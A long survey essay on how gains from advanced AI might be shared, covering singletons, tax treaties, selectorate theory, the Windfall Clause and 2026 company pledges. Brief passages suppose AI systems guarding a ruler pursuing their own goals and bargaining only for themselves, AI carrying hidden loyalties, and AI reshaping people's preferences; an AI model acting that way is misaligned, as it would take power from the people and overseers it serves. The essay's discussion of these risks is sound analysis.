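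The poorer group could launch secretly, or aim a few very fast probes at the best targets. Its chances would also improve if dust and radiation in space limited both groups to the same top speed. But if the richer group knew its rival's plans and could still go faster, it could match these moves. The poorer group would therefore gain most from an agreement to divide space before anyone launched.

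Small communities have sometimes solved both problems together. In the 1970s, according to Assadi, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of fishing licences, which prevented overfishing. They also drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers watched one another and enforced the rules without outside authority, but they could easily see who was in the wrong place, which colonists many light-years apart could not do.

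### Whether states could do this without a singleton

Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competition from producing a world almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage. States could coordinate strongly enough to ban them without a world government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its rivals.

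Strong defences would only partly solve the tax problem. A country that nobody could conquer could safely grow more slowly than its neighbours, but it would still have to stop its investors from taking new investment abroad. In space, strong defences might even make inequality permanent. Sandberg assumes that owners can keep whatever they claim, because they could destroy it before an invader profited from it. That would also protect the winner of a race to claim resources.

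Treaties are more promising, since they already work for some global problems. States limited the use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are trying to build nuclear weapons.

A capital tax treaty would be harder to sustain than the limits on CFCs, because a country that stayed out could attract investment from those that joined. Even if no investor moved, the country outside could grow faster. Suppose countries with 80% of the world's capital tax its income at 50% and grow at 13.5% a year, while the rest don't tax it and grow at 27%, as in the earlier example. The untaxed countries would have as much capital as the members in about 12 years. The members would need to bring nearly everyone in, or limit what outsiders could buy from them, before then.

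Members could also cheat. Assadi discusses a proposal for countries to deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke an agreement. This could work for taxes, but the deposits would have to keep up with growth. If the gain from cheating doubled every year, a deposit worth ten times the initial gain would be too small in less than four years.

AI might help countries enforce agreements by detecting cheating quickly and making threats of punishment more believable. Countries might even build machines together to do the enforcing, but each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them. In a 2015 programming contest on nuclear disarmament, the winning entry was inspection software that looked harmless but could wrongly identify a tiny amount of nuclear material as a warhead.

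Some taxes need less cooperation between countries. If a country taxes companies on what they sell to its residents, a company can't lower its tax by moving its factory abroad. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues review would base companies' contributions to a universal basic capital fund on these sales. This would work as long as companies needed human customers, but a company whose machines mostly produced more machines could stop selling to that country and keep growing.

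Growiec and colleagues also discuss Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which countries agree to cap the production of robots and computing power and to keep AI-run industry inside special economic zones. Companies would bid for permits, and states would pay the proceeds to their citizens as a dividend. This charge would be harder to avoid than an ordinary tax because owners would have to pay it before they built anything. But the plan depends on countries agreeing to the cap and monitoring one another's zones.

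A treaty that controlled capital taxes everywhere and could stop any country from leaving would come close to being a singleton. A weaker treaty could set only a minimum tax rate and let countries decide everything else. It would be easier to break, but it would keep some protections that Bostrom feared a bad singleton would remove. People could still leave a badly run country, and its citizens could see from other countries that a better system was possible.

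## Who would control a singleton, and whether they would share

Bostrom described several ways that other countries can limit the damage when a government ruins its own country. A state with a bad economic system may lose ground to its competitors, or a foreign power may invade. Some of its people may leave, and foreign technology may eventually reach those who stay. The example of more successful countries may inspire reform or revolution. A singleton would have no outside competitors to do any of this, so a bad one could last much longer than a bad state.

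Emigration matters especially for the distribution of wealth, because it gives governments a reason not to take so much that their most productive people leave. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government. But emigration restrains rulers mainly because they want people's work and taxes. After full automation, a ruler might be glad to see people leave, so a world of many states would also lose some of this protection.

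Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. People could then compare them, copy the best and leave the worst. This would help if a regional government went bad, but much less if the central agency did, because that agency could abolish the regions' independence.

The economist Bryan Caplan thought the danger was serious enough to count against any world government. Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book Bostrom co-edited, considered whether a totalitarian government could take over the world and last. In extracts from a draft published by Econlib (2005), he pointed out that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long. Nazi Germany lost a war after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power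 in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives.

Caplan worried that this might have been luck. A totalitarian regime survives only if each new leader still believes in it. While freer countries exist, the regime will fall behind unless it lets its future leaders learn from them, and what they learn may destroy their belief. A world government would have no freer countries to keep up with. Caplan therefore thought the great political danger was movement towards world government, and the great technological danger was anything that solved the problem of succession. Rulers who never died, or AI systems with fixed goals, might solve it.

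In a passage that Econlib (2008) reprinted, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. The figure covers every way such a regime might arise, so it doesn't show how much a deliberate attempt at world government would raise the risk.

In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) answered similar worries by arguing that anarchy also has risks. One of Caplan's readers added that a world government would lack the foreign enemies that dictators often use to justify taking more power. That is an advantage, although a dictator could blame rebels or terrorists instead.

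### Why rulers share

Even a selfish ruler usually has to share with somebody. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, with two colleagues, explained why with selectorate theory in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*. The selectorate is everyone with some role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. It may be just over half of the voters in a democracy, or a few generals and officials in an autocracy.

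In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use the theory to argue that democracy could still work in the far future. A leader can give private rewards, such as money or cars, only to supporters, or can pay for public goods, such as roads and research, which benefit everyone. Private rewards are the cheapest way to keep a few supporters, but a leader who needs millions can't pay each of them much, so public goods become the better choice.

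Suppose a ruler governs 1,000 people and has 1,000 units of revenue. The ruler can divide the revenue among the winning coalition or spend it on public goods that are worth 10 units to each person.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Private reward for each supporter | Value of public goods to each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 501 | 2 | 10 |

The public goods are worth 10,000 units in total, ten times as much as the private rewards. But ten supporters would each lose 90 units if the ruler chose public goods, and they might replace the ruler with someone who chose private rewards. With 501 supporters, a ruler who chose private rewards would risk being replaced.

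The size of the selectorate also matters because it affects how easily a ruler can replace supporters. Suppose any ten of the 1,000 people would be enough. A supporter who helps a rival take over has only about a 1% chance of being among the ten the rival eventually keeps. If a place is worth 100 units, the supporter can expect to gain about one unit by switching. The ruler can therefore pay each supporter slightly more than one unit and keep nearly 990. Ten irreplaceable people, such as the only ones able to operate the ruler's weapons, could demand much more.

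AI could shrink the winning coalition by doing the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and power, draws a parallel with ancient warfare. Bronze could equip only a small elite of charioteers, who dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm much of the population, and power and wealth then became less concentrated. An army of machines might reverse that change by letting a few people fight without help from others. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window* adds that groups may race to consolidate power as the number of people they need falls.

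If a ruler needed nobody, selectorate theory would give them no reason to share, but they might still choose to. Ordinary rulers who give too much to the public may lose supporters to a rival who gives the public less, but a ruler with no rivals could be as generous as they liked. The distribution would depend on what the ruler wanted, and people could not make the ruler keep sharing if the ruler changed their mind.

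Goldstein and Salib think that democracies could avoid this because their laws, not their technology, determine how many supporters a leader needs. If one company owned all the AI systems that did the work, most voters would gain from taxing or seizing it, and a leader could win elections by promising to do so. This could also be true of a democratic singleton. But it works only if whoever controls the automated police and army obeys election results. If they don't, the real winning coalition is the group that commands those machines, however many people vote.

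Goldstein and Salib also use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the threat of revolution makes the rich share. Suppose the poor could revolt this year but probably not in the next nine, and the rich offer them 30 units a year for ten years. The poor expect the payments to stop once the danger has passed, so they value the offer at 30 units instead of 300 and may revolt anyway. If the rich give the poor the vote, the promise becomes believable, because taking the vote away would require broad agreement or a coup.

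AI might undermine this bargain by making revolts hopeless and coups easier. Goldstein and Salib are not convinced that revolts would become hopeless, because new technology could also make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens. They add that the AI systems guarding a ruler might have their own goals and demand a share. That could restrain the ruler, but the AI systems might bargain only for themselves and leave humans with nothing.

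### Whether people would keep any leverage

People influence governments through elections, but also because governments need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need is much of what keeps states aligned with human interests. States have wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders and may turn against a government that hurts the communities they come from.

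AI could remove these restraints gradually, without any group seizing power. A state that got most of its revenue from AI companies would lose less by neglecting its citizens' health and education. Automated security forces would have no relatives among the protesters, and might predict a protest early enough to prevent it. Elections could continue while officials relied on AI systems to write and carry out laws, until neither voters nor politicians really understood what the government was doing.

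Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Goldstein and Salib think this comparison is misleading. In the classic account of rentier states, the money comes from abroad, and only a few people need to collect it. A government that taxed AI systems belonging to its own citizens would still depend on those citizens, who could refuse to pay or shut the systems down. Norway gets a lot of money from oil, yet its government remains responsive to voters.

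Goldstein and Salib's reply is strongest if many people own AI systems and the state can't easily seize them. If a few people own them all, only those few can threaten to stop production. Norway shows that resource wealth need not destroy democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still needs people to work and to serve in its army. Its example doesn't show that democracy would survive if the state needed no human help.

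In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the blogger L Rudolf L makes a similar case to Kulveit and colleagues. He gives three reasons why states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries: moral change, greater wealth, and competition that favored states with free, educated and prosperous populations. AI would make helping people more affordable, and its effect on morality is hard to predict, but it would remove the competitive advantage of having such a population. A feudal lord at least had to keep the peasants alive to profit from their work. Without that need, Rudolf argues, people's freedom and prosperity would depend on the benevolence of the state or the AI's owners.

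Even weak benevolence might be enough to make everyone rich. Rudolf calculates that if the fortunes of American billionaires doubled 16 times in purchasing power, 1% of that wealth would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. At one doubling a year, this would take 16 years. In a multipolar world, competition between states might still prevent such spending. A singleton could afford to keep paying indefinitely, but whoever controlled it would decide whether it did.

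Trammell and Patel are more optimistic about popular leverage. They argue that people can get power either from being necessary for production or from being able to cause destruction. Workers might lose their power to strike but still be able to disrupt society, and the rich would pay to avoid that disruption. They don't expect this to happen automatically. They compare it to physical fitness, which people used to get from their work and now have to get from the gym. A society might similarly have to create a new source of popular power, strong enough to win people a say but too weak to devastate the world.

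How much people could gain by threatening the state would depend on how well it could defend itself. Suppose a group threatens to cause 1,000 units of damage and has a 5% chance of succeeding. The expected damage is 50 units, so a purely selfish ruler would concede up to 50 units to avoid it. If better surveillance cuts the chance to 0.1%, the ruler would concede at most one unit. Even a singleton, which no threat could topple, might make concessions to avoid lesser damage.

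Disruptive power could also go to a few fanatics, who might be more willing to use a dangerous weapon than the millions of people who want a fair income. Each attack would give the state a reason to increase surveillance. Trammell and Patel's proposal is therefore more plausible for limited, widely shared powers, such as the ability to switch off some machines, than for weapons that anyone could use alone.

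People without leverage might still receive support, as many people in rich countries who do little paid work already do. Trammell and Ho explain that such transfers can continue because taxpayers enforce them on one another. If one rich person cheats, the others' taxes pay for the courts that make that person comply. They also describe a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which robot owners cooperate only with owners who give something to everyone else each year. But the owners could renegotiate and drop the gifts, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

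Both arrangements need several powerful parties who can punish one another, so they would not restrain a singleton with a single ruler. Conditions that automation might remove also help sustain today's welfare states. Elderly people vote and have working relatives, and most taxpayers expect to be old someday. A population that would never again be useful to those in power would be in a weaker position than the elderly are now. Still, care for the elderly shows that a society can support people for reasons other than their usefulness, and that such support can become a lasting habit.

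In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, published in February 2026, Kulveit criticises Trammell and Patel's essay for taking too much of today's society for granted. Any forecast that relies on secure property assumes something about who governs, because property is secure only if someone enforces it. Kulveit asks economists to state what system of government they are assuming.

Kulveit also doubts that people's preferences would stay their own. Parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants, sometimes by manipulation but often by explaining consequences or offering new experiences. AI systems far more capable than adults might be able to change what adults want in the same ways. That could reduce people's leverage, because they won't threaten anyone to get a larger share unless they want one. Kulveit suggests that laws might have to protect human minds from some kinds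 of influence, much as they protect children.

To show how quickly unstated assumptions can weaken a forecast, Kulveit imagines an argument that depends on ten of them, each 60% likely to be right. All ten would be right only 0.6% of the time. That calculation treats the assumptions as independent, and a conclusion may still be true even if some of the reasons for it are wrong. Kulveit also doesn't directly answer the claim that disruption gives people power. The better answer is in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where automated surveillance stops unrest before it can put pressure on the state.

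### How a singleton's origins affect who controls it

No outside power could force a singleton to keep its promises, so any restraint on its rulers would have to be built into how it made decisions. Suppose five regional assemblies controlled its security forces, and any three of them could give orders. If an aspiring tyrant had an independent 10% chance of gaining control of each assembly, the chance of gaining control of at least three would be about 0.9%, compared with 10% if a single assembly were in charge. This advantage would largely disappear if the tyrant controlled an AI adviser that all five assemblies relied on.

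Whether a singleton had such safeguards would probably depend on how it came about.

| How the singleton forms | Who holds power at the start | What could restrain them |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | The winning group | Its own values and internal divisions |
| Treaty | The governments that sign | Shared control of the security forces |
| Gradual federation | Member governments and their voters | Elections, courts and established habits |
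| Convergence of values | No single ruler | The shared values, if people enforce them |

Conquest gives the losers the least protection. The winners might be a whole country or only the few people who control its AI systems. If they disagreed among themselves, they might create courts or voting rules for their own safety, but these need not cover anyone else. Even a well-meaning group might fail. Goldstein and Salib imagine a group with a 20% chance of producing a future worth 50% of the best possible, and which otherwise produces nothing of value. Its plan is worth 10% on average, compared with 45% for a democratic alternative that is certain to work, so the group would need a 90% chance of success to match the alternative. These numbers are invented, but they show why good intentions alone are a poor reason to seize power.

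A treaty would spread power among more people at the start, though perhaps not very evenly. Powerful governments could demand better terms, and many governments don't represent their people. Rudolf reports that only about 13% of the world's population lives in liberal democracies. If each government controlled part of the agency created by the treaty, a few dozen rulers might share power among themselves and leave out everyone else.

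Members of a treaty could enforce its terms as long as they kept their own armed forces. But the agency would become a singleton only once it could defeat any of them, and by then they could no longer force it to keep its promises. They could hand over control in stages and stop if the agency broke its rules, but they would still have to trust it at the last stage. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a broad range of groups would ever agree to such a permanent concentration of power. People can already make binding deals through contracts, elections and laws, which they can usually revise if something goes wrong.

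Gradual federation would leave more time to discover mistakes. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which planets mostly govern themselves within larger federations, and each higher level covers more territory but makes fewer demands. Such a federation would be a singleton only if nobody could defy its highest level. Local governments could run courts, collect taxes and organise opposition, so a central ruler who wanted more power would have to overcome institutions that people already used. These institutions might not have enough time to grow during a race to develop AI.

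A democratic federation would also have to decide whether AI systems could vote. Suppose 600 people vote for a policy and 400 against. If each AI system has one vote, the losing side could create 201 loyal AI voters and win by 601 to 600. The other side would then create more, and the election would go to whoever could buy the most computing power. Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting AI systems' total share of the vote, or denying the vote to any that merely follow their owners' wishes. They think such rules may need constitutional protection, so that a temporary majority can't remove them.

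Constitutional protection might not be enough. In the comments on Caplan's draft on Econlib, one reader argued that a carefully planned world constitution would be safer than letting an empire emerge by accident. Another replied that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. The same objection applies to a treaty, but a written constitution could still help by making it obvious when rulers had broken the rules. If the government still needed people to run it, those people could then coordinate their resistance more easily.

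If people's values converged, they would cooperate without a ruler and so would not have to choose one. Their wealth could still be unequal. For example, if everyone came to believe in respecting existing property, a family that already owned most of the world would keep it. People might reach agreement through open debate, but if Kulveit is right about how easily AI could change what people want, whoever controlled the most persuasive AI systems might decide which values everyone came to share.

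## Agreeing to share before anyone knows who will win

People might be able to prevent extreme inequality if they agree early on to share the gains from advanced AI, while each of them could still end up among the losers. Homeowners buy fire insurance for a similar reason. Few will ever have a fire, but each would rather pay a small premium than risk losing everything.

### The insurance calculation

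Suppose ten parties each hold 1 unit of wealth, and one of them, chosen at random, will win a million more. If they don't agree to share, nine end up with 1 unit and one with 1,000,001. If they split the prize equally, each ends up with 100,001.

Whether they should agree depends on how much they value extra wealth. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling adds the same satisfaction no matter how rich someone already is. Then the gamble is worth 0.1 × ln(1,000,001) + 0.9 × ln(1), or about 1.4, and the equal split is worth ln(100,001), or about 11.5. A party would even prefer a guaranteed 4 units to the gamble. But if satisfaction rises in direct proportion to wealth, both options are worth 100,001 and nobody gains from insurance.

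Bostrom and colleagues assume that most actors value extra wealth much less as they get richer. They think the same is true of power, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. An early agreement could therefore guarantee individual rights as well as income.

People might still value extra wealth even when they have very large resources. *Superintelligence 28* mentions that extra wealth could stay valuable for longer if it bought more years of life rather than entertainment that nobody has time for. Bostrom added in 2025 that many actors want to be ahead of others, a desire that no amount of wealth for everyone can satisfy. Someone who wants to fill as many planets as possible with happy people may also value the millionth planet as much as the first.

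Even parties with linear values might agree to share if doing so prevented a dangerous race. Suppose racing has a 20% chance of destroying the prize, and sharing removes that risk. Racing is then worth about 80,000 units to each party, while the equal split is still worth 100,000. Sharing has this advantage only if the parties stop racing once they have agreed to it.

An equal split also becomes harder to agree on once one party is clearly ahead. The table shows the smallest guaranteed holding a party would accept instead of the original gamble.

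| Party's chance of winning | With logarithmic values | With linear values |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 90% | 251,000 | 900,000 |
| 99% | 871,000 | 990,000 |

A party with logarithmic values would refuse an equal split once its chance of winning rose above about 83%. It might still make a deal at 99%, but it would keep at least 87% of the total, leaving at most about 129,000 units for the other nine. Waiting therefore makes any agreement much less equal. But *Superintelligence 28* also mentions another obstacle to an early agreement, which is that few people yet think the project is important.

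### Why everyone might be owed a share

The insurance argument gives parties a reason to share with others who might win. But a subsistence farmer has almost no chance of developing superintelligence, so has nothing to offer in exchange for a share.

Bostrom and colleagues have another argument that does cover the farmer. Superintelligence could kill everyone, including people who never agreed to its development. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She shares the risk, so fairness requires that she also get some of the benefit if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, especially when compensation after the harm would be impossible. Nobody could compensate the girl after a disaster killed her, so she would have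 to receive her share in the cases where she survived.

This argument holds however people value large fortunes, and it still applies after everyone knows who has won, but it doesn't settle how much the winner owes. Someone who would want $10,000 to accept a one-in-1,000 chance of death would presumably want at least $500,000 to accept a 5% chance. Paying that to eight billion people would cost $4 quadrillion, more than thirty times what the world now produces in a year. A winner might become rich enough to pay it, or might argue that better medicine had already compensated everyone. Bostrom and colleagues warn that making people pay for the risks they create, without crediting them for the wider benefits, could discourage worthwhile projects.

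Bostrom and colleagues also draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1971 asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. They point out that part of this veil is real, because nobody is sure who will create advanced AI, or when or where. The real veil hides much less than Rawls's, though, because governments know how many chips and researchers they have, while Rawls's imaginary parties don't even know whether they are rich or poor. A real agreement would therefore probably favour the countries that were already strong.

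From these arguments, Bostrom and colleagues derive three aims:

- **Universal benefit:** everyone alive during the transition gets some share of the gains.
- **Magnanimity:** if a tiny fraction of all resources would be enough to achieve something that few people oppose, such as a basic income for everyone, then it gets that fraction.
- **Continuity:** society stays orderly enough for people to make and keep agreements, and wealth and power don't become more concentrated or change hands more than necessary.

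They suggest two ways to secure magnanimity. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or at least one extremely powerful actor could be slightly generous.

Continuity can conflict with equality because it protects what people already have. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. If everyone received new wealth in proportion to their existing wealth, the richest 1% would get almost half of it, and the Gini coefficient would not change. If total wealth instead grew a hundredfold and everyone received an equal part of the increase, their share would fall to about 1.5%. Protecting existing owners might make them more willing to sign an agreement, but it would make the agreement less equal.

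### The common good principle and the Windfall Clause

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. Developers and governments could endorse this long before they were ready to negotiate a treaty. But the principle doesn't specify how much anyone should receive, so a company that kept 99% of the gains could still claim to follow it.

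O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a more precise commitment. An AI company would promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The payments would work like income tax bands, but the bands would depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would donate:

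- nothing from profits up to 0.1% of gross world product
- 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%
- 20% of profits between 1% and 10%
- 50% of profits above 10%.

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It donates nothing from the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. It donates $488 billion in total, just under 10% of its profit.

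The proportion rises for more profitable companies, but the owners would still keep a great deal.

| Profits, as a share of gross world product | Share of profits donated | What the company keeps, as a share of gross world product |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 18% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 44% | 28% |

The clause could therefore fund a generous safety net and still leave one company with more than a quarter of world output, so it would do more to prevent poverty than extreme inequality.

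A company might sign because the promise costs little while success is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of making such profits by 2060, and put the expected cost of signing at about $650 million in present value. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (Discounting the yearly payments at their rate of 10% gives a figure closer to $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.)

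The low expected cost also matters legally. American company directors must act in the company's interests, but courts allow them to make donations, and courts judge their decisions by what was known at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, shortly after investors valued the company at only $100 million. Zuckerberg later gained more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurdly high pay if anyone had expected it, but the options were reasonable when Facebook issued them.

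Governments could instead tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall, but a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and its donations can go to people in any country. The clause could also require smaller donations from a company whose taxes were already high.

A bigger difficulty is competition from companies that don't sign. Suppose a new data centre would earn a return of 20%, but a signatory in the top band would be left with a return of only 10% after sharing. If its investors required 12%, it wouldn't build the data centre, but a rival that hadn't signed would. The companies most willing to share might then be less likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that signatories must stay competitive, but no schedule of payments can guarantee this by itself. It would help if all the leading companies signed together.

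### Open global investment

People could also insure themselves by owning part of every company that might win. This is one advantage of the open investment model that Bostrom proposed in 2025. In one version, a single company develops AGI and anyone in the world can buy its ordinary shares. Shares with extra votes might be available only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI. Foreign governments, including rivals of the host country, could also invest, perhaps up to 20% each. If several companies were competing, investors could buy shares in all of them.

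This kind of insurance relies on property rights that courts already enforce, so it could start without a new treaty. Influential people who owned shares would also have a reason to oppose attempts to seize the company. Bostrom hopes that foreign governments would race less hard if they expected to share in the profits, but he admits this isn't enough to make America's rivals give up their own AI projects.

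Buying AI shares wouldn't protect people who have no savings or no way to buy them. Those who could invest would be protected only in proportion to their wealth. Suppose one person has $10 million and another has $1,000, and each puts 1% into AI shares that then become a hundred times as valuable. Both nearly double their wealth, but the first is still 10,000 times as rich as the second.

Bostrom acknowledges that people in poorer countries would have very little influence per person. He asks what realistic alternative would give them more, since an American government project would exclude everyone outside the United States. Governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for people who couldn't afford them. This would help most if they bought before share prices reflected the expected gains.

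Owning shares wouldn't fully protect foreign countries. Taxes on the company's profits would go mainly to the host country. The host might also ban exports of the most powerful AI, in which case foreign shareholders would receive dividends while their countries fell behind militarily.

### Why a winner would keep its promise

A commenter on *Superintelligence 28* expected everyone to support the common good principle until one party gained an advantage and refused to share. The commenter's only hope was that the parties would collaborate so closely from the start that none could cheat and seize control.

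The history of the atomic bomb shows how easily a winner can abandon such a promise. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States agreed in writing to cooperate on the bomb, and British scientists joined the Manhattan Project. In 1946, after the bomb was built and used, Congress passed a law that ended most of this cooperation. Bostrom cites the wartime agreements as an example of how short-lived America's international commitments can be.

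An unreliable promise can still be better than none. In the ten-party example, suppose the winner has a 50% chance of keeping its promise to split the prize equally. With logarithmic values, the agreement is worth about 6.4 to each party, compared with 1.4 for the gamble. But this assumes the parties give up nothing in return. A country that shut down its own AI programme and then received nothing might have been better off without the agreement.

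Courts can enforce a contract against an ordinary company. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to pursue a social purpose as well as profit, can also sue it for neglecting that purpose. But courts depend on a government stronger than the company, so a company with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore their rulings. A government with such an advantage could change the law.

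Shared ownership makes cheating harder because the winner would have to take what already belonged to others. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres and AI models abroad, so that the host government couldn't seize everything at once. Other countries could also hold digital keys to the data centres. Each country would regularly send a signed message, and the machines would run only if enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop them.

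The keys would protect the other countries only until the winner found a way to disable the mechanism or built data centres without it. The keys could also let six countries threaten to shut everything down unless they received more than their agreed share.

If a company gives away some of its shares before it wins, the recipients don't need to trust it as much, because it can't keep those shares for itself later. It could still reduce their value by issuing many new shares or moving its best technology to another company, so the recipients would need legal protection against this.

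The parties might also build the agreement into the AI, by training it to refuse orders that would break the agreement and letting one another inspect it. This could restrain a winner that was too powerful for any court. However, the inspectors would have to be sure that the AI had no hidden loyalties and that the winner couldn't secretly retrain it, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee either.

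### What had been promised by late 2026

Some AI companies had begun committing to share by late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. According to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic had contributed about 847 million shares by 20 November. These shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, or roughly $9 per person worldwide.

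As with the Windfall Clause, the fund's share can rise as the company grows. The limit depends on how each step up in the company's value is measured. If Anthropic became ten times as valuable and each step was 50% of the original value, there would be 18 steps and the fund could reach 41% of the company. If each step was 50% above the last, there would be five steps and the fund could reach 15%. The board could also decide to add nothing.

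Anthropic contributed the shares early, but it still controls them because it owns the fund. The fund is a limited-liability company (LLC), which can give money directly to individuals as well as to charities. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that an LLC is exempt from the minimum yearly spending rule for charitable foundations and can disclose less about its activities. Before Anthropic contributed the shares, the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf told the reporters that the announcement was more a statement of intent than an action.

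The people who might benefit from the fund also have no vote on whether it grows. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and that its trustees choose new trustees. Shareholders elect the other three directors, and a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of that vote. This arrangement could stop investors from cancelling the company's commitments, but there is little evidence about how long such arrangements last. Fortune (2026) reported on a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter about companies that give guardians of their mission the power to override investors. There had been only three such companies. By June, one had failed, one had been through a major crisis, and the third was preparing to sell shares to the public.

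Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic estimated that its commitments would together direct about 20% of its shares to the public good.

Pollard and Grantham-Philips also reported that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which controls the company, committed $1 billion to grants. In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and pay the returns directly to people. OpenAI reportedly offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its shares to the US government to start the fund (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Elon Musk promised to give one share of SpaceX "to every kid in America" in 2027 (The National, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*, 2026).

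Musk's promise and OpenAI's offer to the US government would mainly benefit Americans, so they would do little for the girl in Azerbaijan. Anthropic hasn't limited its fund to one country, but it hasn't decided who will receive the money.

American politicians were also considering ways to share the gains. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a US sovereign wealth fund in June. If it were created, the fund could give the public a legal claim to the gains that didn't depend on a company's generosity.

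Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may also want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. Giving the government shares could provide some of that insurance. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, a new safety rule that reduced the company's value by $100 billion would cost the government $5 billion.

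## Whether extreme inequality is bad when everyone is rich

Suppose ten billion people all live better than the richest person alive today. They have excellent health, very long lives, beautiful homes and machines to do their chores. Providing all this takes 5% of what the world produces. One person, the owner, receives 99% of the rest, and everyone else shares the remaining 1% equally.

The owner then has about 94% of the world's income, and the Gini coefficient is 0.94. Everyone else shares just under 6%. Each of them would have about 17 times as much if everyone had an equal income.

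In a very unequal world where everyone is rich, nobody goes hungry, lacks medical care or has to take a bad job. The inequality could still be bad if people who are already rich would gain from having more, or if inequality can be wrong for reasons unrelated to poverty.

### How cheap it could be to make everyone rich

Bostrom and colleagues use "cornucopia" for the vast wealth that superintelligence might bring. In their example, everyone receives a basic income of $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the income alone would cost about $304 trillion a year. That would be 5% of a world output of about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, depending on how economists adjust for prices.

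The economy would need about six doublings to get there. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about 210 years. Hanson has argued that machines with human-level intelligence could make the economy double every year or even every month.

Someone with $40,000 a year doesn't live like a billionaire. Output would have to double 17 or 18 times before 5% of it could give everyone $100 million a year. Even then, not everyone could have an original Vermeer or the best house on a particular bay, so the test case assumes that other pleasures make up for not having them.

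Bostrom and colleagues' aim of magnanimity depends on great wealth. If a very rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its output, giving that much rather than nothing would make an enormous difference, while giving 10% rather than 1% might matter much less. They apply the same reasoning to a government that cares mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals. Such a government may allow factory farming while the country is poor, but at some level of wealth it will pay to end the practice.

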